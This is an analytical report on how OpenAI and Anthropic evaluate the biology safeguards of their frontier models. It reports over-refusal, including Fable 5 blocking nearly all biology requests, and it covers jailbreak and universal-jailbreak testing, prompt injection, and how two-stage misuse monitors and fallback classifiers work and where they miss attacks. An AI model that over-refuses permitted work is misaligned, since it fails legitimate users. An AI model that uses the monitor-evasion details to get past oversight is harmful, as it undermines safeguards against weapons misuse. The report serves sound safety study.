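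OpenAI avoids this problem with GPT-Rosalind, its specialised life-sciences model, by changing the training. It trained GPT-Rosalind-5.5, a version of GPT-5.5, not to refuse sophisticated biology queries, and uses vetted access as the primary safeguard. Such a model should score badly on the refusal evaluation's dual-use prompts by the standards for ordinary users, and the low score would show that the training had worked. Its safety depends on whether OpenAI approves the right organisations and notices misuse by the people inside them, neither of which a refusal test measures.

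According to OpenAI's *Introducing new capabilities to GPT‑Rosalind*, eligible organisations get each new Rosalind model as it comes out. The addendum for GPT-Rosalind-6, which OpenAI published on October 30, 2026, again lists vetted access as a safeguard, along with controls on the model's behaviour and on the surrounding system. OpenAI is therefore running at least three arrangements for biology at once: a strict one for suspicious accounts, a permissive one for approved laboratories, and the ordinary one, which the refusal table describes.

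### Reprinted scores

A card usually includes scores for older models. These may differ from the scores published at launch because, OpenAI explains, comparison values may come from later versions of those models. The biology scores for GPT-5.6, however, did not change between the July and September cards. Sol's scores, first published in July, are 0.943, 0.911 and 0.989 in both, and Luna's are also identical. GPT-5.5's scores match across the two cards as well, but that model was already out in July, so its scores in the July card were already a reprint.

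OpenAI most likely carried the old biology results forward, because a model's answers vary from one run to the next and nine scores would be very unlikely to match if the test had been run again. In the cybersecurity tables of the same two cards, Sol's score on production conversations changed from 0.981 to 0.983. OpenAI had put new versions of Sol and Luna into ChatGPT in August, so the Sol in September's table is probably not the one that most ChatGPT users had by then.

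The same thing may already have happened to the newer models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), an update from October 7, covers another round of safety tests 15 days after those models came out. A score quoted for "GPT-6 Sol" should therefore include its date.

It is reasonable to carry old results forward, but the comparison between Sol and Astra is fair only if Astra faced the same prompts and grader in September as Sol did in July. Printing the results side by side implies that it did, but OpenAI doesn't say so in its discussion of the biology results. OpenAI also renamed the measure from "not unsafe" to "safe" between the two cards, which looks harmless because the old scores didn't change.

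### Why scores from different cards may not be comparable

OpenAI warns that the policies, graders and datasets behind its general safety benchmarks change over time, so readers should generally not compare scores in a current table with scores that appear only in older cards. These reasons also apply to the biology scores.

Even if the policy stays the same, a new grader may flag usable detail in a response that the old one passed as too vague to matter. New prompts can bias the comparison in the least obvious way. Red teamers tend to save the attacks that worked, so a test set built from their findings will contain requests that earlier models failed. Those models then look worse than they would on a fresh set, and their successor looks better by comparison. OpenAI chose the prompts in its general benchmarks because existing models had handled them badly, but it doesn't say whether it chose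 the biology prompts the same way.

Because of these problems, some scores can't be compared. GPT-5's reasoning model scored 0.921 in August 2025, and GPT-6 Astra scored 0.998 on severe prompts a year later. But the older score came from a set written entirely by red teamers, so it would be wrong to conclude from these two scores that OpenAI cut its failure rate from 7.9% to 0.2% in that time, though the model may well have improved by that much or more.

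Reasoning effort, meaning how long a model thinks before it answers, can also vary. For the August update to GPT-5.6, OpenAI ran its safety tests at the lowest settings in use, because those account for the vast majority of conversations. The biology tables for GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 do not include the effort setting. If extra thinking helps a model recognise a dangerous request, a score obtained at high effort would overstate how well the model refuses such requests at the settings most people use.

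It is also unclear how much the test differs from the training data. OpenAI trains its models on synthetic and production examples of biological requests, then tests them on prompts from the same two kinds of source and from red-teaming. Keeping the test's synthetic prompts out of training prevents the model from memorising them, but it could still become good at the kind of prompt that OpenAI's methods produce. SecureBio's external BioTIER benchmark provides the best reassurance, since it showed the same pattern from Sol to Astra, with more refusals of harmful requests and slightly more of benign ones.

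### Missing sample sizes and pass marks

OpenAI does not say how many prompts are in each group or who or what graded the responses, and it does not publish error bars. It reports 95% confidence intervals for the jailbreak tests in the same card, so their absence here is hard to explain.

Readers can infer a little of the missing information from the scores. If each response either passes or fails and all count equally, a score of 0.998 requires at least 400 graded responses, because one failure among fewer would give a score below 0.9975, which would not round to 0.998. The benign group could be much smaller, since one failure in 91 responses would give Sol's score of 0.989.

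The next table shows the estimated number of responses OpenAI would need from each model for a standard 95% test to distinguish the change from chance, assuming the responses are independent. Comparing two models prompt by prompt could require fewer responses. Running a small set of prompts many times would give less information than the same number of independent responses.

| Change in error rate | Responses needed per model |
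|---|---|
| Severe, GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra: 5.7% to 0.2% | About 100 |
| Benign, GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol: 8.3% to 1.1% | About 100 |
| Benign, GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra: 1.1% to 2.2% | About 1,000 |
| Severe, GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol: 4.2% to 5.7% | About 1,600 |
| Dual use, GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol: 7.4% to 8.9% | About 2,600 |

Astra's improvement on severe prompts is therefore very unlikely to be due to chance, and Sol's fall in over-refusals is probably real too. The smaller changes are much less certain. With 400 severe prompts, the "slight safety regression" in Sol would amount to about six extra failures, which could easily be due to chance. The doubling of over-refusals in Astra could be one extra refusal in a set of 91.

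OpenAI refers to a safety bar but doesn't say what score a model needs to meet it. It released Sol with scores of 0.943 and 0.911, so any minimum it had in July can't have been higher than those. Nobody outside the company can tell how much lower a model could score and still be released.

### GPT-6.2

The comparison above stops at the GPT-6 family, and Astra's scores can't be assumed to apply to its successor. OpenAI found that GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol were worse at resisting jailbreaks, so it adjusted both models' refusal boundaries for high-risk requests. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a newsletter review of the card, Mowshowitz (2026) approves of OpenAI's openness about the problem but describes it as only partly mitigated.

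The adjustment probably made the models more cautious, which could raise the safe completion rate on severe and dual-use prompts but worsen results on benign ones. A higher score would then partly reflect the repair of a weakness that this evaluation was not designed to measure. Refusals also changed between pre-release versions of GPT-6.2 Astra. SecureBio tested an early version that rarely refused a set of evasion requests when its classifiers were off, and OpenAI corrected the fault.

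## Jailbreak tests and the defender success rate in the GPT-6 Astra card

A model that refuses almost every dangerous biology question asked openly can still provide such help in response to a jailbreak, an input designed to get help the model was trained to refuse. OpenAI therefore tests jailbreaks separately. For GPT-6 Astra, it ran one test with a fixed set of attacks and another with attackers that adapt during a conversation. OpenAI ran both on the model without its monitors, and says the complete product is much harder to jailbreak.

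### A fixed set of attacks

For the static test, OpenAI had attacker models, including its automated red-teaming system GPT-Red, write prompts meant to get past the safety training of its GPT models. The prompts cover biology, violence and cybersecurity, and are the same for every model. A model's score is the share of attacks in which it refuses to give unsafe help. The biology scores are below, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

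| Model | Biology: high risk | Biology: severe |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 Thinking | 11.5% (8.3–14.9) | 12.1% (8.8–15.5) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 5.8% (3.6–8.1) | 10.3% (7.4–13.5) |
| GPT-6 Astra | 97.3% (95.6–98.7) | 98.2% (96.8–99.5) |
| GPT-6 Sol | 85.8% (81.8–88.9) | 81.3% (77.0–84.9) |
| GPT-6 Luna | 73.8% (69.1–77.9) | 73.0% (68.3–77.2) |

If OpenAI calculated the intervals in a standard way, their widths imply roughly 400 attacks in each category. Astra would then have failed to defend against about 11 of the high-risk attacks and 7 of the severe ones.

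The jailbreak test is useful because it revealed a difference between GPT-6 Sol and Astra that their refusal scores did not show. Both models scored 0.998 on ordinary severe prompts, but under attack Sol gave unsafe help in 18.7% of severe cases, about ten times Astra's 1.8%.

GPT-5.6 Sol responded safely to 94.3% of ordinary severe prompts but withstood only 10.3% of the severe attacks. OpenAI expected low scores from its earlier models because it designed the attacks to beat them. Choosing attacks this way can make equally robust models look very different. Suppose two models each fail 10% of all possible attacks, and their failures are unrelated. On a test built from the attacks that beat the first model, the first will score 0% and the second about 90%. The rise from 10.3% to Astra's 98.2% therefore probably exaggerates the improvement, though the published figures don't show by how much.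 Comparisons within the GPT-6 family should be fairer, since none of its models was the original target.

Astra's own score will probably fall one day for the same reason. The score leaves little room for a better model to show improvement, so OpenAI will eventually need harder attacks. If it picks ones that beat Astra, Astra will score poorly on the new test even though it hasn't changed.

Astra had another advantage because OpenAI trained it against attacks written by attacker models. A model could learn to recognise patterns in one attacker's prompts without becoming harder to jailbreak in general. To check for this, OpenAI took half the prompts in each category from an attacker that it had not used to produce training data. It reports only the combined scores, but even if all of Astra's failures came from the unfamiliar attacker, Astra would have failed 5.4% of that attacker's high-risk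 biology prompts and 3.6% of its severe ones. This is good evidence that Astra's robustness extends beyond the attacks it trained on, at least to those of another automated attacker.

### When the attacker can keep trying

In the multi-turn test, the attacker can probe the model over several messages and change approach based on its answers. OpenAI derived these attackers from its internal red-teaming exercises and says they are quite different from the ones it used in Astra's training. A response scores badly if it could meaningfully help with the harmful request.

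OpenAI reports the result as a worst-case defender success rate, which depends on how many attempts the attacker has. If the attacker has *n* attempts, the model succeeds only if it gives no unsafe help in any of them. One failure in 100 attempts counts as a defeat, as would 50.

If a model withstands a single attempt with probability *p*, and the attempts are independent, it withstands all *n* with probability *p*ⁿ.

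| Success on one attempt | Over 10 attempts | Over 100 attempts | Over 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.8% | 98% | 82% | 14% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

Success rates of 99% and 99.8% look almost identical in a test with one attempt per prompt. Over 100 independent attempts, though, the 99% model would usually fail at least once, while the 99.8% model would usually withstand them all. To have a 99% chance of withstanding all 100, a model would need a 99.99% success rate per attempt.

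Real attempts are not independent, however, and the formula can be wrong in either direction. It underestimates the success rate if a model's failures are concentrated in a few requests. For example, a model that always withstands 99 requests out of 100 and always fails on the other one has a 99% success rate on one attempt. Repeating each request 100 times doesn't change the outcome, so its success rate over 100 attempts is also 99%.

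The formula overestimates the model's chance of withstanding every attempt if the attacker learns along the way. Suppose each of the first 50 attempts has a 0.2% chance of working, and the attacker then discovers something that raises the chance to 2% for the next 50. The model would withstand all 100 attempts only 33% of the time, compared with 82% if the chance had stayed at 0.2%. The extreme case is a universal jailbreak, which works on many different requests without a redesign for each one. Once an attacker has one, nearly every later attempt may succeed.

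A developer therefore has to run repeated attacks to measure how well a model withstands them. Astra's static score of 98.2% averages over many different attacks, each written to be difficult, and none of them could adapt to Astra's answers. Putting that score into the formula would therefore give a nearly meaningless 16% chance of withstanding 100 attacks.

Grader mistakes also add up as the budget grows. If a grader wrongly marked 0.5% of safe responses as unsafe, a perfect model would appear to withstand 100 independent attempts only 61% of the time. OpenAI acknowledged with GPT-5.6 that at high budgets both the model and the grader have to perform reliably in every scenario. It expected results at those budgets to vary more and called them "directional rather than definitive". GPT-5.6 Sol performed about as well as GPT-5.5 on that version of the test.

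OpenAI plots Astra's defender success rate against the attacker's budget and reports an improvement over earlier models. It names Astra and GPT-6 Sol as its most robust frontier models across the static and multi-turn tests. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) adds that the improvement over GPT-5.6 Sol extends to longer interactions. GPT-6 Luna also improved, but OpenAI warns that part of the gain may come from Luna declining more requests of every kind, even harmless ones.

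OpenAI's commentary on the curve does not discuss biology separately. In the static test, GPT-6 Luna withstood more of the cybersecurity attacks than GPT-6 Sol (87.5% compared with 79.8%) but fewer of the severe biology attacks (73.0% compared with 81.3%). A model's overall robustness is therefore a poor guide to its robustness in one subject, and a ranking based on all subjects together could be wrong for biology.

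The term "defender success rate" can also mislead, because OpenAI uses it for the static scores as well, and for tests of prompt injection, in which someone hides malicious instructions in material that the model reads. Astra scored 99.79% on one of those tests, but that is an average over single queries, so it is little evidence of whether Astra would withstand a hundred attempts in a row.

### What counts as robust enough

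OpenAI gives no pass mark for either test in its discussion of Astra's jailbreak results. It released GPT-6 Luna with a score of 73.0% on severe biology attacks, so any private minimum it applied to all its High-rated models can't have been higher than that.

OpenAI's October update on GPT-6 Sol and Luna includes jailbreak tests, and *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports others for GPT-6.1 Terra. OpenAI released the GPT-6.2 models even though they resisted jailbreaks less well than their predecessors, so it evidently does not require a new model to match the previous one's resistance.

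OpenAI instead judges the safeguards as a whole, through the internal report and leadership decision described earlier. It expects an attacker to need repeated help, so it relies on refusals, blocks and bans to create "meaningful friction". It accepts that some universal jailbreaks probably exist for any model of this kind, and aims to make finding one take considerable time and effort.

The attacker's effort is arguably a better standard for this threat than a success rate. A system that scores 98% on one set of attacks could score 50% on a harder set, whereas the hours a skilled person needs to break it relate directly to the danger. But OpenAI doesn't say how many hours would be enough, so outsiders can't check whether Astra meets the standard.

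The clearest evidence on how long safeguards take to break comes from cybersecurity. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, tested GPT-5.6's safeguards over several rounds before launch. OpenAI reports that UK AISI found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round, often within hours. The testers could read the monitor's reasoning and the exact wording of the policies, so an outsider would presumably need longer. OpenAI worked to fix these jailbreaks, but UK AISI expected further testing to find similar ones. OpenAI gives no corresponding result for biology, where the monitor performs better, so breaking the biological safeguards could take a very different amount of time.

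### The monitor around the model

A model that fails these tests may still be part of a product that withstands the same attacks. An early version of GPT-6.2 Astra rarely refused evasion requests, but SecureBio found that every version with full production safeguards refused them throughout the assessment.

In GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra, and again in Astra, OpenAI uses two kinds of fast classifier in the first stage of its misuse monitor. One is an updated version of the classifier from earlier models, and the other uses the model's internal activations. If either flags a conversation, a slower reasoning model reviews it in the second stage. A disguised request therefore has to get past both classifiers to avoid this review, but the reasoning model probably has to review more harmless conversations too.

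OpenAI trains and tunes its activation classifiers separately for each model because activation patterns differ between models. OpenAI allows the classifiers to pause a response only in higher-risk uses. In its account of the work leading up to Astra, OpenAI describes them as a way to detect cyber abuse, and it has published less about what they add in biology.

GPT-6 Luna uses the safeguards that OpenAI designed for GPT-5.6 Luna, which does not have activation classifiers. GPT-6 Luna therefore seems to have one layer of protection fewer than the other GPT-6 models, and it has the lowest biology scores among them in the static jailbreak test. OpenAI matches safeguards to each model's capabilities, which is reasonable because a less capable model would give an attacker less help. But whether this justifies lighter protection for Luna depends on how much less capable it is in biology, since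 OpenAI rates it High along with the others.

GPT-5.6's monitor has a recall of 94.8% in biology and 80.6% in cybersecurity. These figures cover the whole system and count anything the first stage misses, whereas the figures for ChatGPT agent cover its two stages separately. OpenAI found that the reasoning stage performs about as well for GPT-5.6 and Astra as it did for GPT-5.5.

The test set contains borderline or plausibly high-risk conversations from real traffic, cases from OpenAI's investigations team, and synthetic examples of behaviour that had not appeared in real use. Subject experts and OpenAI staff checked them. The borderline cases should make the test harder than normal traffic. But OpenAI already knew about the real conversations, so the set can't include misuse that nobody has noticed, unless a synthetic example happens to resemble it. The monitor may be worst at catching such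 misuse. OpenAI also gives GPT-5.6's recall without a precision figure, so readers can't tell how many harmless conversations the monitor flagged to reach 94.8%.

OpenAI reports a second recall figure for GPT-5.6, from a test closer to a real attack. It developed six proxy tasks that stand in for parts of its four Critical-tier scenarios. When red-teamers attempted the tasks, the safeguards caught 93.5% of their key prompts. OpenAI calls this an early result and is still adding scenarios, tasks and prompts. It doesn't explain how it chose the key prompts.

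The danger of a 6.5% miss rate for a Critical threat depends on how many answers the attacker needs. If an attacker needs five separate pieces of help and keeps trying until each one gets through, each would take about 15 independent attempts on average, or about 77 in total. The safeguards would catch about 72 of them. That should give OpenAI plenty of chances to notice the account and ban it, although the attacker could spread the requests over several accounts.

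The worst-case defender success rate would count the defense as failed after an attacker's first success, so it is stricter than OpenAI's threat model requires if the attacker needs many answers and has to struggle for each one. With a universal jailbreak, the attacker no longer has to struggle for each answer, because one discovery could make all the remaining steps easy.

### Searching for universal jailbreaks

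OpenAI concentrates on universal jailbreaks when it attacks the whole system. Its automated search on GPT-5.6 used more than 700,000 A100-equivalent GPU-hours, or about 80 years on a single Nvidia A100 chip. OpenAI estimates 200,000 GPU-hours for Astra, but this covers only one part of the testing and excludes the computing power used by the attacker models, so the smaller number does not show that OpenAI tested Astra less. Much of the internal testing was also done with access to Astra's reasoning and OpenAI's safeguard policies, which should make weaknesses easier to find.

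Most of the detailed results concern cybersecurity. OpenAI tested its best universal jailbreak for GPT-5.6 on CyberGym, a set of cybersecurity tasks. With blocking switched off, the model completed 83.0% of the tasks with the jailbreak and 83.6% without it, so the attack barely reduced its ability. With the safeguards on, the jailbroken model's success rate was initially 10.0% and fell to 0% after OpenAI made further changes. The 0% applies only to that attack, which OpenAI had found and could specifically defend against.

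OpenAI retested known jailbreaks against Astra's biological and cyber safeguards and found no material regressions. It also searched for new jailbreaks, found some that produced help with developing software exploits, and added mitigations. OpenAI does not say whether it found any new biological jailbreaks.

OpenAI also commissioned four private red-teaming organisations to attack each release. The GPT-5.6 testers had access from June 3, 2026, about five weeks before launch, and could see how the classifiers labelled their requests and read the monitor's reasoning. OpenAI says it mitigated everything they found. For Astra, OpenAI mentions feedback on blocking decisions at each stage, but not access to the monitor's reasoning. If the Astra testers had less information, a clean result from them would be slightly less reassuring. OpenAI doesn't name the organisations or say how many hours they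 spent.

None of the four organisations found a jailbreak for Astra that met OpenAI's severity criteria, which are separate from Anthropic's severity levels. Testers first assess "coverage gain", which appears to mean how much forbidden help a jailbreak unlocks. If there is a gain, they measure how much ability the model loses under the jailbreak. An attack that gets past the safeguards but leaves the model unable to do the work is less serious.

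In cybersecurity, OpenAI measures this loss with ExploitBench, a test of exploit development. Testers use a small part of it for screening, then the full benchmark to help set the severity rating. OpenAI names no equivalent for biology. Its testing of GPT-5.6 had a similar gap. A jailbreak first had to produce forbidden output on several examples, graded with separate criteria for biology and cybersecurity, but the longer tests that followed, CyberGym and ExploitBench, cover only cybersecurity.

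The clean result is therefore harder to interpret for biology. It could mean that no biological jailbreak unlocked a worrying amount of forbidden help, or that some did but testers judged the answers too poor to matter, using a method that OpenAI has not described.

OpenAI could reduce the uncertainty by running its biological capability tests through any jailbreak that passes the first stage. If a jailbroken model still scored well on virology troubleshooting, the attack would clearly have left the model's knowledge intact. This test would be less direct than ExploitBench, because testers can run an exploit to see if it works, while a good answer about a failed experiment is still far from a weapon. But it would let OpenAI measure "capability degradation" in biology using questions it already has.

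## Claude Fable 5 and its successors: blocking by classifier

OpenAI relies first on its models' own refusals, whereas Anthropic protects its most capable models largely by falling back to a weaker model. Much of that protection therefore depends on the classifiers that trigger the fallback, and Anthropic has published few figures on their accuracy in biology.

### From ASL-3 to CB-1 and CB-2

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 with AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections, the safeguards against misuse and theft that its Responsible Scaling Policy required for models at the CBRN-3 threshold. Anthropic also used "ASL-3" to rate the model itself.

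By June 2026, Anthropic was rating chemical and biological capability in two tiers under version 3.3 of its policy. A model has CB-1 capabilities if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain known kinds of chemical or biological weapons and deploy them with potentially catastrophic results. This is close to OpenAI's High tier. A model has CB-2 capabilities if a well-resourced team working on novel chemical or biological weapons could use it in place of one of the few world-leading specialists they would otherwise have to recruit.

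Anthropic treats its recent models as CB-1 and gives them protections it still calls ASL-3, which include real-time classifiers, a bug bounty, plans for responding quickly to jailbreaks, and security against theft of the model. As in 2025, the rating is a precaution. Anthropic says it is difficult to be fully confident that any model has passed the CB-1 threshold.

### Why the CB-2 judgement was close

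In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic concluded that the model behind both products does not reach CB-2, but called this "a much less clear and obvious judgment than with previous models".

The strongest evidence on the other side came from an exercise in planning how to protect a crop from a hypothetical engineered disease. Six biologists with doctorates, three of them specialists in plant disease, each had 16 hours to work with an expert in using language models. Two of the three teams without a specialist beat every team with one on both scientific quality and feasibility. Expert graders estimated that the same work would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI.

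Six teams is a very small sample. If all six had been equally good, generalists would have taken the top two places by chance one time in five. Every team also used the model, so the exercise can't show that the specialists would have won without it. Anthropic ran a similar exercise on the next model, Mythos 5.1, with two specialist and three generalist teams. The specialists came out marginally ahead, but the graders could not reliably tell the two groups' submissions apart. Together, the exercises suggest that specialists keep at most a small advantage when planning on paper.

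Experts who tested Mythos 5 for weapons-related help also called it the strongest model they had evaluated. Several said it did work they would otherwise have sought from a specialist consultant.

Anthropic put more weight on the model's weaknesses. Mythos 5 recombined published knowledge well but rarely produced ideas that reviewers considered new. It tended towards over-complicated designs and sometimes carried out plans despite having identified flaws in them. In a separate trial, five three-person teams used it to develop catastrophic scenarios, and every plan still had critical gaps under close review. Anthropic could not test the model's biological designs in a laboratory, so it doesn't know how many would have worked.

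Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 was close to the CB-2 threshold. The model could probably speed up a well-resourced team of experts working on a novel weapon, and might already replace a world-class specialist in a few areas. Anthropic therefore added new biological safeguards even though the model had not crossed the threshold, which makes the CB-2 verdict less important than it looks.

However, classifiers can't protect a stolen copy of the model. Anthropic thinks a determined and well-resourced state could have a significant chance of gaining access to the model's capabilities without the classifiers, for example by theft. It rated the overall risk from novel weapons as low, but higher than for any of its earlier models.

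### One model, two products

Fable 5 is the version of the model for general use. The other version, Mythos 5, at first went only to partners in Project Glasswing, which defends critical software, so it was of little use to biologists. Anthropic has since opened a Life Sciences Verification Program for vetted professionals. It had recently expanded the programme when it released the latest pair of models in November, according to *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026).

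The name "Mythos" can mislead readers of the cards. In the *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic uses it for tests of the model with no added safeguards. The model a verified laboratory gets still has safeguards, though more permissive ones, so a Mythos test score doesn't describe exactly what that laboratory will use.

Fable 5 has two sets of biological classifiers. One targets harmful chemical and biological uses, and Anthropic puts it on all its recent frontier models. The other, new with Fable 5, covers a much broader range of biology and chemistry. When one of the new classifiers fires in Anthropic's apps, the user sees a notice and the latest Claude Opus model answers instead, though its answer may be slightly weaker. Through the API, developers get a block and a reason code by default, but they can turn on the fallback to Opus.

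Fallback protects against misuse only if the second model is weaker in biology. At launch that model was Opus 4.8, and by August it was Opus 5. In the *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5, published in July, Anthropic reports that the model did about as well as Mythos 5 on automated biological tests, and slightly better on some. On SecureBio's virology test, Opus 5 scored 0.59 and Mythos 5 scored 0.56. After Anthropic later updated its version of the test, Opus 5 scored 0.55 and Mythos 5 scored 0.59.

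Anthropic did not run expert red-teaming or human trials on Opus 5. It judged the model weaker than Mythos 5 mainly because of how it handled long projects. In one experiment, a model had 24 hours and $10,000 to design 30 proteins that would bind to one target but not to a near-identical one. Mythos 5 delivered all 30. An early version of Opus 5 delivered 17 unranked designs on its first attempt and none on its second, because it got stuck checking its own work. This comparison rests on only three runs, and a skilled user might be able to keep Opus 5 from getting stuck.

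If Opus 5 is nearly as good at short, well-defined tasks, a researcher with a single question loses little when the system falls back to it, but neither does an attacker lose much. Fallback would protect more against misuse in long projects, which also worry Anthropic most. The fallback model's robustness matters too. paddo (2026) notes in *The Cage Is in the Table Now* that every successful attack in Anthropic's tests of Fable 5.1 ran on the fallback model, though this observation is not specific to biology.

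### What Fable 5 answers

Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) divides biology requests into four groups.

| Group | Examples | Fable 5 since August 7, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Clearly harmful | Developing a biological weapon | Does not answer |
| Dual-use | Virology, toxicology, molecular design | Does not answer; falls back to Opus 5 |
| Safety margin | Requests that are very likely benign but close to dual-use work | Does not answer; falls back to Opus 5 |
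| Clearly benign | Lab results, symptoms, biology lessons, many clinical tasks | Answers |

For an ordinary user, the harmful and dual-use groups differ in what happens after the fallback to Opus 5. Opus 5 has classifiers against weapons work but lacks the expanded restrictions on dual-use research, so it should refuse to help with a weapon but may well answer a virologist's question about dual-use research. OpenAI instead has the original model give a general explanation.

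Anthropic uses two examples to explain why it treats whole fields as dual-use. Making a live vaccine requires growing the pathogen it protects against. The blood-pressure drug captopril came from research that isolated toxic components of snake venom. An attacker can exploit this overlap by describing a dangerous task as ordinary research.

### The launch choice and the August revision

When Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June, it blocked almost all biology requests. The alternative was to delay the release for everyone by weeks or months while it improved the classifiers. Anthropic said in the June card that it had prioritized coverage and robustness over precision to launch sooner.

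On August 7 Anthropic replaced the biology classifier with a more precise one. To build it, the company rewrote the classifier's "constitution", the written rules that separate allowed from restricted content, and described benign uses in much more detail. After consulting internal and external experts, it produced new training data from the rules and retrained the classifier. In Anthropic's tests, the new version reduced biology-related fallbacks across the company's products by about 85%.

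Anthropic did not publish a rate of missed harmful requests with this figure. It says only that it verified the new classifier would "still generally trigger" for harmful and dual-use research content, and "generally" could mean 80% of the time or 99%.

The 85% reduction in fallbacks doesn't show whether the new classifier still catches harmful requests, because these are too rare to affect the figure much. Suppose the old classifier caused 10,000 fallbacks, 10 of them for harmful requests, and the new one causes 1,500, including the same 10. That is a reduction of 85%. If the new classifier missed all 10 harmful requests and treated everything else the same way, the reduction would be 85.1%.

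In the June card, Anthropic promised that a coming edition of its periodic risk report, which assesses all of its models and safeguards together, would comprehensively review its safeguards against novel weapons. Anthropic published that report in August, but it covers the company's models and actions only up to July 15, more than three weeks before the new classifier went live. Anthropic says that it released Fable 5.1 in September with the same biological safeguards as Fable 5, presumably in their revised form. The September card's chapter on biological risk gives no error rate for them.

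### How often fallbacks occur

At launch, Anthropic said Fable 5's safeguards triggered in under 5% of sessions on average. That figure covers all subjects, so it doesn't show how often biologists triggered them. If, for example, 2% of sessions concerned biology and nearly all of those triggered a classifier, the average could still be well under 5%.

The figure puts a rough upper limit on the share of sessions that biology fallbacks still affected after August. Even if biology had accounted for every triggered session, an 85% reduction would leave fewer than 0.75% affected, assuming the number of fallbacks per affected session stayed about the same. Neither figure gives the rate among biology questions alone, which a laboratory would need to decide whether Fable is worth using.

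Outside evidence is mostly anecdotal, and neither of the following accounts reports how often biology questions were blocked. The day after launch, The News International's *Why Anthropic’s Mythos-class Claude Fable 5 refuses to answer basic biology questions* (2026) described the blocks as refusals. That is accurate for developers who kept the API's default setting, but app users got an answer from Opus 4.8. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, found the range of biology questions sent to Opus 4.8 sometimes comically broad.

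The closest thing to an outside measurement concerns subjects other than biology. In July, users suspected that Anthropic had made Fable 5 less capable. According to paddo, an outside benchmarking company showed within a day that the model was unchanged and that a classifier was passing the hardest tasks to Opus 4.8. In September, Anthropic published scores for both Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. Fable 5.1 scored 5.1 points lower than Mythos 5.1 on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work, because its cybersecurity safeguards interfered with tasks unrelated to cybersecurity.

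The 5.1-point loss in performance probably understates how often fallbacks happened, because the score would not fall if Opus completed the task after a fallback. A similar comparison in biology would be useful. SecureBio has run its BioTIER benchmark on Claude models, but its fixed set of expert-written prompts can't show how often the classifiers interrupt ordinary work.

### Scores on harmful requests

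Anthropic's cards also include a general test of how models respond to harmful requests. In the single-turn version, the model responds once to each prompt, and the score is the share of responses that do not help with the harm. The prompts cover 16 policy areas in seven languages. A matching set of benign prompts measures over-refusal.

Anthropic reports two sets of results for each model. The API results come from the model without a system prompt, the instructions a product gives a model before the user writes anything. The claude.ai results come from the model with the system prompt that Anthropic uses in its chat product.

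| Model | Harmless responses, API | Harmless responses, claude.ai | Over-refusal, API | Over-refusal, claude.ai | Fallback classifiers on? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 97.09% | Not offered | 0.03% | Not offered | No |
| Fable 5 | 96.94% | 98.51% (later 99.54%) | 0.01% | 0.49% (later 0.59%) | Yes, in the June card |
| Opus 5 | 96.34% | 98.54% | 0.09% | 0.47% | No |
| Fable 5.1 | 94.67% | 99.53% | 0% | 0.34% | No |

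Anthropic combines all 16 areas in each of these scores, so none of them measures biology alone, and a large change in one area can have little effect on the total. If biological weapons were one of the 16 and all areas counted equally, a rise in the failure rate on biology from 1% to 10% would lower the total by less than 0.6 points, which is about the size of the gap between Fable 5 and Opus 5 on the API.

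Fable 5.1 did slightly worse than its predecessors on the API. It scored 1.7 points below Opus 5, and the margins of error do not overlap. Anthropic attributes most of this difference to questions about illegal drugs, with smaller contributions from disordered eating and targeted violence. Typically, the model refused the explicit request but then gave practical detail meant to reduce harm. Anthropic grades such answers strictly, and says that many of them discouraged drug use. Nothing in this explanation suggests that the model handled single questions about biology worse than its predecessors did.

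The Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 scores were also measured under different safeguards. In June, Anthropic tested Fable 5 with its classifiers and model switching turned on. In September, it tested Fable 5.1 without the additional production safeguards, but printed the old API score for Fable 5 beside the new result. Mythos 5 is a fairer comparison because Anthropic tested it without those safeguards too. The rate of harmful responses rose from 2.9% for Mythos 5 to 5.3% for Fable 5.1.

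Fable 5's classifiers seem to have made almost no difference to its API score, since its score and Mythos 5's are within each other's margin of error. This is not evidence that the classifiers fail, because they cover only a few subjects and much of the test concerns others, such as violence and drugs.

Fable 5's claude.ai score changed between cards, unlike the biology scores that OpenAI reprinted. It was 98.51% in June and July but 99.54% in September, although its API score stayed the same. Anthropic attributes changes in older models' scores to routine updates of its evaluations. Fable 5.1's 99.53% looks like an improvement of a full percentage point over the June figure, but the September table shows no improvement.

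The over-refusal column is the most misleading for biologists. In June Anthropic reported that Fable 5, tested with its classifiers on, refused 0.01% of benign requests through the API, though at the time it was blocking almost all biology requests. If biology had made up a sixteenth of the benign prompts and each block had counted as a refusal, the rate would have been about 6%. Either the test contained very little biology that could trigger the classifiers, or an answer from the fallback model counted as a success. Either way, the over-refusal rate leaves out the blocking that biologists were complaining about.

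### Longer conversations

Anthropic separates biological weapons from other harms in its multi-turn test. Policy experts describe a user's persona, aims and tactics, and a Claude model plays that user in a conversation with the model being tested. The score is the share of conversations in which the tested model behaves appropriately throughout. Each subject has its own grading rules, so a biology score can't be compared with, say, a child-safety score.

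Anthropic charts the biology results, and its written commentary gives only the direction of change. Anthropic found Opus 5 broadly comparable to Opus 4.8 across all subjects. On the API without a system prompt, Fable 5.1 did worse than Mythos 5 on biological weapons, although the two were comparable overall. The claude.ai system prompt and the production safeguards both helped close the gap.

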